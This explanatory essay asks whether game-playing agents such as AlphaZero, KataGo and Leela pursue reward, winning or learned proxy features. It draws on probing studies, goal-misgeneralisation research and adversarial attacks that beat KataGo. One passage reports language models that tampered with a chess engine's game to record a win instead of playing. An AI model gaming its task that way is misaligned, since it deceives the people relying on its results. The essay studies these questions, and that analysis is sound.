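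Training adjusts the network to predict the results of the games and the moves the search rated highly. The better network then guides the next search, which produces better moves to learn from.

Gwern argues that a system like this optimises reward. Given enough time, tree search reaches the end of every line and finds the true results, so errors in the network's evaluations no longer affect the choice of move. If the network overvalues captured pieces, the search will find the positions where capturing loses and stop capturing there. On this view the network is only a cache of earlier search results, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what it computes. The network also learned its predictions from reward, so further training keeps correcting them. As evidence, Gwern cites the sacrifices that programs make when they are ahead, since the search passes back only wins and losses.

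Turner thinks his claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* applies to AlphaZero too. He accepts that a program would optimise reward if most of its power came from searching directly for reward. But AlphaZero mostly searches for positions its network rates highly. Training the network on reward and improving it through search doesn't guarantee that the whole system's goal is reward. Its goal might instead be something that coincided with reward in the past. Turner's examples are winning, capturing pieces and "something stranger". He also suspects that he and Gwern mean different things by "optimization target".

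A network can misjudge a position, but Gwern thinks an error that the system corrects as it searches and trains doesn't give the system another goal, any more than a mistake in arithmetic would.

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* takes a position in between, describing programs like AlphaGo as a mixture of direct search for reward and rules of thumb. The network has distilled these rules from earlier searches, and they guide new ones. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points and added that he had already granted that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does maximise reward.

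Defining "reward" precisely resolves part of the dispute. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it gets the result from the rules in its simulator, and the training log isn't in the search tree. Even an unlimited search would therefore pursue the result of the game rather than a high entry in the log, and in chess the correct reward is the result. So for a program that can represent only the game, Gwern's "reward" is hard to distinguish from "winning", which Turner lists as an alternative to reward.

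How far the search looks ahead determines whether the program's moves depend on the network's predictions or on the results of finished games. If someone reversed the results that the search finds at the ends of games after training, but left the network alone, a search that reached the end of every line would play to lose. A short search from the opening would reach almost no finished games, so it would still head for positions that the network predicts it will win. It would start playing to lose only near the end of the game. Gwern's description fits the unlimited search, and Turner's fits the short one.

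### Limited search in games with known answers

Researchers can use games with known solutions to see how far a limited search corrects its network. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of perfect solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

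A standard AlphaZero program trained on the result alone was far from perfect. Kong and colleagues recorded 60 games of self-play for each board:

| Game | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |

The Chomp percentages count only positions that the player to move could win. The first player can win from the start on both of these boards, but in all 120 games the program's first move turned the winning position into a losing one. It ran only 800 simulations per move, while a 9×10 board allows 5,625 different sequences of just two moves.

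Some of the mismatches behind the Connect Four percentage may be slow wins, because the solver counts only the fastest win as correct and this program had no reason to prefer a fast win to a slow one. Other mismatches were real mistakes. In one sample game, the program's opening move turned a won position into a lost one.

Kong and colleagues found that play on the rectangular Chomp boards became consistently correct only towards the end of a game, when few squares were left. In their sample game on the 10×11 board, the first three moves were all mistakes, but every later move from a winning position was correct. This would be expected if search corrects the network once the search can reach finished games. But small positions may also be easier for the network itself to evaluate, so this isn't proof.

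In another experiment, Kong and colleagues kept the reward, the rules and the number of simulations the same, but trained the network with a penalty whenever its suggested moves differed from the solver's. Agreement with the solver rose to 94.8% on the 9×10 board and 100% on the 10×11 board, where all 60 games were perfect. In Connect Four it rose only to 84.9%, still with no perfect games. At this amount of search, improving the network changed the moves a great deal. If the network were only a cache in the sense Gwern needs, a better one would have saved time but left the moves the same.

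Even the improved network was unreliable in positions unlike those in its usual games. On the 10×11 board, it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random play.

The study also complicates the claim that reward eventually corrects the network. The network learns to predict results against a copy of itself, and that copy makes mistakes. In the Connect Four games, the player to move won 14.4% of the positions they would have lost with perfect play by both sides, because the opponent lost the advantage. The training data would count those positions as wins. More games would teach the network its chance of beating its current opponent, which can differ from the result of perfect play until the opponent stops making such mistakes.

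These results support Turner's claim about what guides a limited search, but not his suggestion that this guide might track something other than winning. A network that predicts wins inaccurately would make the same mistakes. To show that the network tracked captured pieces, for example, researchers would have to find that its errors favoured captures.

The programs were also small. They trained on 7,000 games of Chomp and 14,000 of Connect Four, whereas Wu's main KataGo run used 4.2 million. On square Chomp boards, where mirroring the opponent is the basis of a simple winning strategy, the same kind of program played perfectly in sample games. Kong and colleagues didn't vary the amount of search, so their experiments can't show how quickly more search would remove the errors.

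Even much more training doesn't remove every error. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks by specially trained opponents on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and KataGo too searches before it moves. Gwern's argument is right about the limit, and better training and longer search bring a program closer to it. But in a game as large as Go, a program must still rely on its network's evaluations for most of the game, and there it pursues whatever the network rates highly.

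### The network without search

AlphaZero's network can also play without search, by choosing the move it rates most probable. Wu notes that the first version of AlphaGo played well enough this way to produce useful training games. Gwern's argument about search doesn't apply here unless the network has learned to search internally, because nothing else looks ahead to the end of the game and corrects a bad suggestion.

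It is harder to say what this player is after. Reward never directly strengthens its moves, as it would in policy-gradient training. KataGo's move suggestions, for example, come from reducing the loss

$$-\sum_m \pi(m)\log\hat\pi(m)$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the share of the search's attention that went to move $m$, after some cleaning up, and $\hat\pi(m)$ is the probability that the network gives it. This loss is lowest when the network copies the search. The reward affects the moves only indirectly, through what the search preferred.

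If the search sacrifices territory to protect a lead, the network will learn to suggest such sacrifices in similar positions. It will then seem to be pursuing a win, though it might have learned only to match certain board patterns with certain moves. In that case, it would keep making the same sacrifices in positions where they no longer help.

A player could also use the other output, by trying each legal move and choosing the one after which the network predicts the best chance of winning. This player would have a more definite goal, a high predicted chance of winning, and would pursue it even where the prediction was wrong. The same weights can therefore support one player that imitates a winner and another that chooses moves by their predicted chance of winning.

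KataGo's network also contains information that need not be a goal for either player. Wu trained it to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. This sped up learning because the network got feedback on which part of the board it had misjudged, as well as on who had won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that KataGo doesn't use the ownership predictions when it plays. A researcher who found them inside the network would have found information it had learned rather than a goal.

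### Winning by breaking the rules

An agent normally can't cheat in self-play. In Kong and colleagues' programs, for example, the software blocks illegal moves before the search considers them. Training therefore can't distinguish an agent whose goal is to win within the rules from one whose goal is to get the software to record it as the winner.

Philosophers disagree about whether a cheater can win. On Suits's view, a cheater can't, because someone who breaks the rules is no longer playing the game. *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game* (2018) raises the obvious objection that cheaters do sometimes seem to win. It also considers whether players who cheat before the game begins are really playing it. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, thinks the idea that cheaters can't really win survives among philosophers mainly because of Suits's influence.

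We can describe an agent's goal without settling this. An agent that wants a win in Suits's sense would decline a falsified result, while one that wants to be declared the winner would accept it. The two would play the same legal chess unless they had access to the software that keeps the score.

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess engine, and some of the models tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. By Suits's standard, under which a player cannot win a game by breaking its rules, those models did not do what they were told, even if the software recorded a win.

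These models got the goal of winning from the prompt, not from playing chess against themselves. A model could have interpreted the instruction to win as a request to make the program report a victory. Tampering would also fit a model that was pursuing a high score from whatever was checking its work, or one that had learned to finish tasks by any available route. It therefore shows that a model told to win doesn't always treat the rules as part of winning. It is only weak evidence about agents that learned to win through self-play, most of which never had access to a scoring program.

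## Features of good play as learned goals

A *feature of play* is a property of positions that correlates with winning, such as having more pieces, more territory or a safer king. An agent rewarded only for winning will usually be ahead on several such features when it receives the reward. It might therefore come to pursue the features themselves, as the agent in the coin example learned to run right.

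The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an early example of people describing a program this way in *Brainstorms* (1978). He recalled a chess programmer complaining that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because anyone playing the program could expect to chase its queen around the board. But no line of the program's code contained that rule, and the habit emerged from computations about other things.

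Dennett counts such a description as true if it reliably predicts what the program does, even when nothing inside the program matches it word for word. That standard suits learned goals, since nobody writes those into a network either. But it doesn't settle whether the program has a goal or a mistaken belief. A program might bring its queen out early because it overrates this as a way of winning, or because it wants the queen out whether or not that helps.

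### Evidence of winning, or a goal in itself

Suppose an agent chooses the move with the highest value of

$$U=P(\text{win})+\lambda m$$

where $m$ is its lead in material at the end of the game, counted in pawns, and $\lambda$ is how much it cares about material for its own sake. If $\lambda$ is 0, being a knight ahead can still affect the agent's choices, but only by changing its estimate of $P(\text{win})$. The agent then treats material as evidence of winning. If $\lambda$ is above 0, material is also one of its goals.

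Suppose the agent now chooses between two moves. One gives up its queen, worth about 9 pawns, which leaves material level but forces checkmate. The other keeps the queen and wins 95% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0, the agent gives up the queen, because 1 is more than 0.95. Even if $\lambda$ is only 0.01, it keeps the queen, because 0.95 + 0.09 = 1.04, which is more than 1.

An agent with no interest in material would also keep the queen if it wrongly thought the sacrifice won only 90% of the time. So keeping the queen is evidence of a goal only if the agent knew the sacrifice would win.

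The same problem affects a test in which a trained chess network plays, without retraining, a variant where the first player to lose all their pieces wins. The network would presumably keep protecting its pieces and lose nearly every game. This would not show whether its goal was to keep pieces or to win, because the input to AlphaZero's network consists of the recent positions and a few facts such as castling rights, and doesn't include the new rule.

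A fairer test would train a network on many variants, with each variant's rules described in its input, and exclude this one from training. Researchers could first check that the network could interpret the new description, for instance by having it identify the winners of some finished games. If it did so correctly and still hoarded its pieces, it would be pursuing pieces instead of a win.

### What AlphaZero's network knows about chess

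McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network as it trained for a million steps. They scored positions from human games for concepts such as material and king safety, mostly using the hand-written formulas in the chess engine Stockfish 8. They then tried to predict these scores from the activity in each of the network's 20 layers, using a *linear probe*, a weighted sum with most of its weights at or near zero. If a probe predicts well on new positions, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

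Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position. After 64,000 steps, probes on the later layers explained more than 75% of its variation. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise around 32,000 steps.

To find out how the concepts related to the network's forecast of the result, McGrath and colleagues fitted

$$\hat v=\tanh(w\cdot c+b)$$

where $\hat v$ approximates the forecast, $c$ lists the concept scores, $w$ gives each a weight and $b$ is a constant. Material began to matter after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights had settled near the values that beginners learn by 128,000 steps.

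These weights don't show that the network pursued material. Training pushes the forecast to match game results, and players with more pieces win more often, so an accurate forecast should rise when the network captures a knight. McGrath and colleagues also caution that a probe can detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and that it shows correlation, not that the network uses the concept.

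In the trained network, the probes for threats and for differences in piece count did best in early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use this information to calculate something else and then discard it, as one would expect if the information serves as evidence. But later layers might instead keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The games are better evidence. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The version from step 32,000 handled material well but seemed to underestimate the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version from step 64,000. Since that later version would give up pieces for an attack, it didn't value pieces above everything else.

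One could reply that the later version was pursuing a safe king and a strong attack instead of material. But if each counterexample adds another feature, the combination becomes a closer approximation of the chance of winning. The hypothesis then makes no distinct prediction unless it names positions where the combined features and the chance of winning still diverge.

A feature that an agent learns as a goal might not have a name. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts in AlphaZero that began without a human list. The researchers kept only the concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and that did not appear in human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions. If AlphaZero had a goal other than winning, it might be one of these unnamed patterns, which tests for material or king safety would miss.

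### How much a piece is worth when the rules change

How well material predicts winning depends on the rules. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained a new network from scratch for each of nine chess variants. For each variant, they played 10,000 fast games and fitted a formula that predicted the result from the difference in piece counts. Dividing by the weight for a pawn gave the relative values of the pieces:

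| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Forcing stalemate wins | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In ordinary chess, a knight is worth about three pawns, so giving up two pawns for a knight is a good trade. If pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns, and the same trade is slightly bad. An agent that pursued the ordinary piece values for their own sake would keep making the trade after learning the new rule, while an agent that used them as evidence of its chances of winning would stop.

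Tomašev and colleagues didn't run this test, since each of their networks was trained on only one set of rules. They also fitted the piece values to game results, not to anything inside the networks, so the values show how strongly each piece predicted winning, a relationship the networks could have learned.

Researchers could run a version of the earlier thought experiment about reversing a search's results by using the chess variant where forcing stalemate wins. Its legal moves are the same as in ordinary chess, so a network trained on ordinary chess could play it without changes to the network, using a search that scores stalemates under the new rule.

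### Rewards for features in Capture the Flag

AlphaZero's designers rewarded only results, so any interest in features of good play had to come from learning. The Capture the Flag agents that Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2019 had a separate reward for features by design. In the game, two teams each tried to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures when time ran out won.

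One result per game is little to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward for events such as picking up a flag, capturing it or tagging an opponent:

$$r_{\text{internal}}=\sum_k w_k n_k$$

Here $n_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, and $w_k$ is the agent's own weight for it. Reinforcement learning trained each agent's policy on this internal reward. Population-based training selected among 30 agents by how likely they were to win, copying their networks and their reward weights, which it occasionally altered. The reward weights therefore evolved towards values that helped agents win. OpenAI Five had similar rewards, but its designers chose the weights by hand.

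In this arrangement, wanting reward and wanting to win are different goals, even for an agent that knows nothing about how training works. Suppose an agent gets an internal reward of 1 for capturing a flag and 0.2 for tagging an opponent (these weights are invented). With the score tied and time almost up, it can run for home with the flag, which succeeds half the time, or stay and tag three opponents. Running has an expected internal reward of 0.5 and tagging earns 0.6, so an agent that wants internal reward stays, while an agent that wants to win runs for home.

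Selection would reduce the weight for tagging only if agents lost enough games in situations like this to affect their rankings. Even perfectly tuned weights would describe the policy's reward rather than its goal.

### When a feature can survive training

An agent can learn to pursue a feature of good play instead of the intended goal when training rarely punishes the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. In its example, a mouse's cheese nearly always lies in the top-left corner of a maze, so heading for the corner is almost as good as heading for the cheese.

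Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations where pursuing the feature gives a bad result, and scale returns to run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the feature perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. Suppose training stops once average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This policy meets that condition if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. It would still fail in deployment if pursuing the feature often conflicted with achieving the goal there. The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy, not that it is likely to.

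Their remedy is an adversary that chooses the training situations to maximise the agent's *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's return. The adversary would soon put an agent that ignored the cheese in mazes with the cheese somewhere else. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return on any mix of the available situations. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind worked better than training on random mazes, though they didn't always prevent the problem.

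If an agent overvalues some feature, it takes a different kind of opponent from the one in self-play to find the weakness. An opponent could win by steering the game into positions where the feature is misleading. In self-play, however, the opponent is a copy that overvalues the same feature, so it has no reason to steer there and would see nothing to gain if it arrived by chance.

### A superhuman program that expects to win and loses

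*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes training opponents like this against KataGo. As in the attack on the humanoid runner, researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million simulations per move.

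The adversary loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs the same way.

For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring. One explanation is that KataGo wants to win but falsely believes the ring is safe. Another is that in self-play it may have learned to pursue safe-looking groups and the territory they surround, rather than exactly winning. What its designers call the chance of winning might then measure success at that goal, because it almost always coincided with winning in training.

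The sudden collapse in confidence fits both explanations. A program whose goal is to win should lose confidence when it detects the coming capture, but so should one whose goal is to keep its groups safe, since the ring is no longer safe. KataGo's designer also built a preference for points into its search, but that doesn't explain the losses, because a program that loses a big group loses points as well as the game.

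Two kinds of test could separate the explanations:

- *A choice between the ring and the game.* Researchers could set up a position where KataGo can save its ring and lose by half a point, or abandon the ring and win elsewhere. The search would have to be deep enough to see both results. A program with a false belief should abandon the ring, while one that wants safe groups for their own sake should save it.
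- *A corrected forecast.* Researchers could change the network's activity so that it recognised the danger, then check its suggested moves. If the moves still protected the ring after the forecast had fallen, the network would be pursuing something other than the result it predicted.

The second test could be tried on a few channels in layer 26. Activity in those channels diverged sharply when the researchers compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. Training on ring positions changed the channels' activity in a similar way to breaking the ring. But McGrath and colleagues warn that altering a network's internal activity can push it so far from its normal range that later computations stop making sense.

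The false-belief explanation looks better for the complete program. The program's search chooses moves mainly by their predicted results, so correcting the predictions would change its moves almost automatically. More search also makes the attack less successful, as one would expect if the program lacked information.

An earlier attack supports the same conclusion, although at first it looks like better evidence for a different goal. The adversary left a few weak stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo's network, playing without search, passed as if the territory were already its own, which ended the game. Human players would normally have agreed to remove those stones, but they counted under the rules KataGo was using, so KataGo lost 99.9% of the time. When KataGo searched with eight simulations, the same adversary won only 15% of games, although a version that modelled KataGo's search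 exactly still won 88%.

### Why the weakness is hard to remove

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that Go programs didn't generalise like a person, who would watch out for every ring of stones after learning that rings can be captured. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, they tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo's developer had already tried to defend against the original adversary by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against that adversary, but further training produced one that made a larger, longer ring. It won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that used 65,536 simulations per move.

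Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary that hadn't taken part in those rounds also captured a ring, and it won 81% of games against the final version at 512 simulations per move. It used less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo had.

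The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. Attacks using rings still beat the new network. Since the weakness isn't specific to one type of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An agent that meets only opponents that play as it does may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that fails for rings. This resembles overfitting to a training partner, except that KataGo remains superhuman against ordinary opponents.

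These results count against a simple version of the false-belief explanation. KataGo seems to have many separate misjudgements about particular shapes, and fixing some leaves others, rather than one mistaken belief about rings that a few examples could correct. The results don't support a simple alternative goal either. Another of the new adversaries, which won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, got it to give away two stones for no benefit and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing. A desire for territory or safe groups would not explain giving away those stones.

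### Predicting learned goals from training

It would help to predict which features an agent will learn as goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with another object. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes containing two objects. They used 276 pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

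The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had never required them to choose between these objects. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo-style score based on three quarters of an agent's results. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Across 108 agents, shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Features from the first stage often kept their value after the second stage. When both objects shared a feature, such as being red, that feature's value grew, and the new object's other feature gained less value than it would have if the objects had shared nothing.

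To predict preferences from training, Brown and Young give every feature a value $w$ and add up the values of an object's features. If all features are equally easy to learn and the agent never confuses them, training on an object changes the values by

$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{v^*-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the object and a 0 for every other feature, and $v^*$ is the total value the object reaches by the end of training. The update divides whatever is still missing from that total equally among the object's features. With $v^*$ set to 1 and all values starting at 0, it gives:

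| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent that had already learned to like red needed to learn less about crosses, and it kept its liking for diamonds.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting second object in the maze, and could then identify the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. This fell to 79.0% when they ignored attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Predictions were almost as good for training sequences they had left out of the fitting. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did nearly as well, so the model's predictions depend mostly on which features an agent trained on.

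The agents in Brown and Young's study had no opponents. They all used PPO and the same type of network, and each training sequence ran only once. The study shows that learned goals can be predictable when researchers know the relevant features in advance and can vary them freely. But in Go, nobody had listed rings as a relevant feature before the adversaries found them.

The maze results may not carry over to chess, where they would suggest that AlphaZero's early reliance on material would persist and hold back what it learned later. In the mazes without distractors, an agent that still liked diamonds lost nothing, because the second stage contained no diamonds. But a chess program that keeps grabbing pieces will meet opponents who punish it, and by Kramnik's account AlphaZero did learn to sacrifice. In self-play, an agent is most likely to keep relying on a feature if its copies never learn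 to exploit that reliance.

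## Models of the opponent: knowledge or goal

Material, territory and king safety are facts about the board, but an agent trained against opponents may also learn about the player on the other side. Its *opponent model* is whatever information it holds about how that player plays or what it will do next. An agent that has "internalised" opponent modelling might be doing any of three things:

- *Predicting in order to win.* It uses what it knows about the opponent to choose better moves, and would ignore the opponent if that worked just as well.
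- *Seeking information for its own sake.* It would give up some of its reward to find out how the opponent plays.
- *Wanting the opponent to lose.* It aims at the opponent's defeat, and would accept a worse result for itself to bring that about.

Predicting the opponent in order to win is a skill that could serve almost any goal. Seeking information for its own sake and wanting the opponent to lose are goals, because the agent would give up something else for them.

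One can test whether an agent wants information by making it give up points to get it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent throws either 60% rock or 60% scissors, with equal probability, and splits its remaining throws evenly. An agent that doesn't know which opponent it faces does best with rock, which averages 0.2 points a game. If it knew, it could average 0.4 against either one. The information is therefore worth 0.2 points a game, or 2 points with ten games left, if the agent has no other way to find out. After the last game it is worth nothing. An agent that still gives up points for it at that stage wants the information for its own sake, provided it understands that no games remain. If it doesn't understand this, it may just have a habit of scouting, because scouting increased its reward throughout training.

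### "I win" and "you lose"

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can't win without its opponent losing. Suppose an agent cares about its own reward and also, with weight $\kappa$, about keeping the opponent's reward low. The opponent's reward is the negative of its own, so

$$U=r_{\text{me}}-\kappa\,r_{\text{opp}}=(1+\kappa)\,r_{\text{me}}$$

For any $\kappa$ above −1, maximising $U$ leads to the same choices as maximising $r_{\text{me}}$. An agent with $\kappa=0$ cares only about its own result, while one with $\kappa=10$ cares mainly about the other side's defeat. An agent with $\kappa=-0.5$ wants its opponent to do well, but half as much as it wants to do well itself. All three would play the same chess, so no amount of chess training can favour one over the others.

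A third player can separate some of these goals. Suppose only one of three players can win, and the agent has two moves:

| Move | Agent wins | Rival A wins | Rival B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Second | 35% | 5% | 60% |

An agent that wants to win chooses the first move, and one that wants Rival A to lose chooses the second. But an agent that wants all its rivals to lose also chooses the first move, because they all lose only when it wins. So this test detects only hostility towards a particular player.

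An offer that benefits both sides detects the more general kind. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark for language models, supplies useful terms. A party's *surplus* is what a deal gives it beyond what it could get by walking away. The *total pie* measures the value that the deal creates, and the *pie share* measures how much of it each party claims. Suppose an agent can choose between two deals:

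| Choice | Agent's surplus | Other party's surplus | Total pie | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large deal | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| Small deal | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

If $\kappa$ is 0, the agent takes the large deal. If $\kappa$ is 1, so that only the difference between the two parties' points matters, it takes the small deal. If $\kappa$ is more than 4, it walks away, giving up 6 points to deny the other party 4. The agent has to believe that nobody will rank the two parties afterwards, because otherwise an ordinary desire to win could also lead it to take the small deal.

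*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where both sides can gain. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated opponents that responded only to the previous round. It had to work out which kind it was facing from the history of the game. The learning agents ended up cooperating, but they defected when the researchers revealed the opponent's identity at the start or removed the simple opponents from training.

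Weis and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that adapts to its opponent during a game is open to extortion. They trained a new agent against a frozen adaptive agent, and the new agent learned to push its partner into unfair cooperation. When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperating. The same ability to read an opponent led to extortion against one partner and cooperation with another, as one would expect if it served the agent's own payoff. Steady cooperation is also evidence against a desire for the other side to lose. But these agents were trained on a game in which helping a partner can increase an agent's own reward, so their behaviour doesn't show what agents trained on chess would do.

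### When it pays to know the opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't need an opponent model. *Student of Games* (2021) calls such play "perfect defence", but in rock-paper-scissors it never profits from an opponent's mistakes. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of an opponent that has thrown rock a thousand times in a row, against which it seems sensible to throw paper more than a third of the time.

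Doing so creates a weakness that the opponent could exploit in turn. Against the earlier rock-heavy opponent (60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors), three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average against this opponent | Worst average against anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each throw a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Rock ⅓, paper ⅔ | +0.27 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | +0.40 | −1 |

The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the exposure. The best policy depends on how far the agent trusts its model. Suppose the opponent sticks to its habit with probability $q$ and otherwise plays the best reply to whatever policy the agent has chosen. The equal mix is best if $q$ is below 56%, the middle policy between 56% and 83%, and always throwing paper above 83%. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes similar compromises in larger games, where an agent can greatly reduce its exposure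 while giving up only a little of what it wins from the opponent.

A more cautious agent could wait for evidence. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) proposes playing the equilibrium until a statistical test shows that the opponent's strategy is far enough from it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes "safe" exploitation as trying to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. This is impossible in a single game of rock-paper-scissors, because any policy except the equal mix loses on average to some opponent.

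*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) presents an agent for Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards. The agent tracks how often its opponent folds, calls and raises. It first learned to predict opponents while playing the equilibrium strategy. Training then moved it towards the best reply to each opponent, and moved it further for more exploitable opponents.

Against 12 opponents it hadn't trained with, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did (a big blind is a standard unit of betting). One opponent that raised far too often accounted for about two thirds of the total gain, at 0.821 per hand. StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy against an opponent that called slightly too often, and 0.050 worse against the equilibrium strategy itself. This last figure doesn't show how much an opponent could exploit StratFormer,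 because an equilibrium player doesn't try to punish departures from equilibrium.

StratFormer's training explicitly scores its predictions of the opponent's actions, but this doesn't make prediction one of its goals. An agent that wanted accurate predictions would steer towards situations where its opponent was easy to predict. StratFormer's training doesn't reward moves for doing that. The predictions are information that training makes the network produce, like KataGo's forecasts of who will own each point on the board.

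### What Leela assumes about its opponent

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on the AlphaZero approach, sometimes gives *odds*, starting the game without one or more of its pieces. A program missing a knight would probably lose against perfect play, so it has to rely on its opponent making mistakes.

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting for this, called contempt. The user enters the rating gap between the two players, and the program adjusts its predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss to match. For games at knight odds, the suggested setting treats Leela as 250 points stronger than its opponent. With invented numbers, the effect might look like this:

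| Assumed opponent | Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Exchange pieces | 10% | 85% | 5% | +0.05 |
| Equal | Complicate | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.10 |
| Weaker | Exchange pieces | 20% | 78% | 2% | +0.18 |
| Weaker | Complicate | 65% | 20% | 15% | +0.50 |

The better move changes although the goal doesn't. The adjustment affects only the search, not the network's candidate moves, so the developers recommend examining at least 10,000 positions for it to work as intended.

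Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board, and it neglected the weaknesses that their absence left among its pawns. The developers therefore trained special networks. The training games, described in Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), were played at knight odds between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. The resulting network won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 of its knight-odds games against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

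In these networks the assumption about the opponent is part of the weights. The later piece-odds network trained on games in which White was the stronger player, so the developers have to swap the colours in its input to play Black with it. A user can remove contempt by setting the rating gap to zero, but can't switch off what the odds network has learned in the same way. Against an equal opponent it would presumably still seek complications, and an observer might conclude that it liked them for their own sake. A network can play as if its opponent is weaker because all its training opponents were, without inferring anything about the current one.

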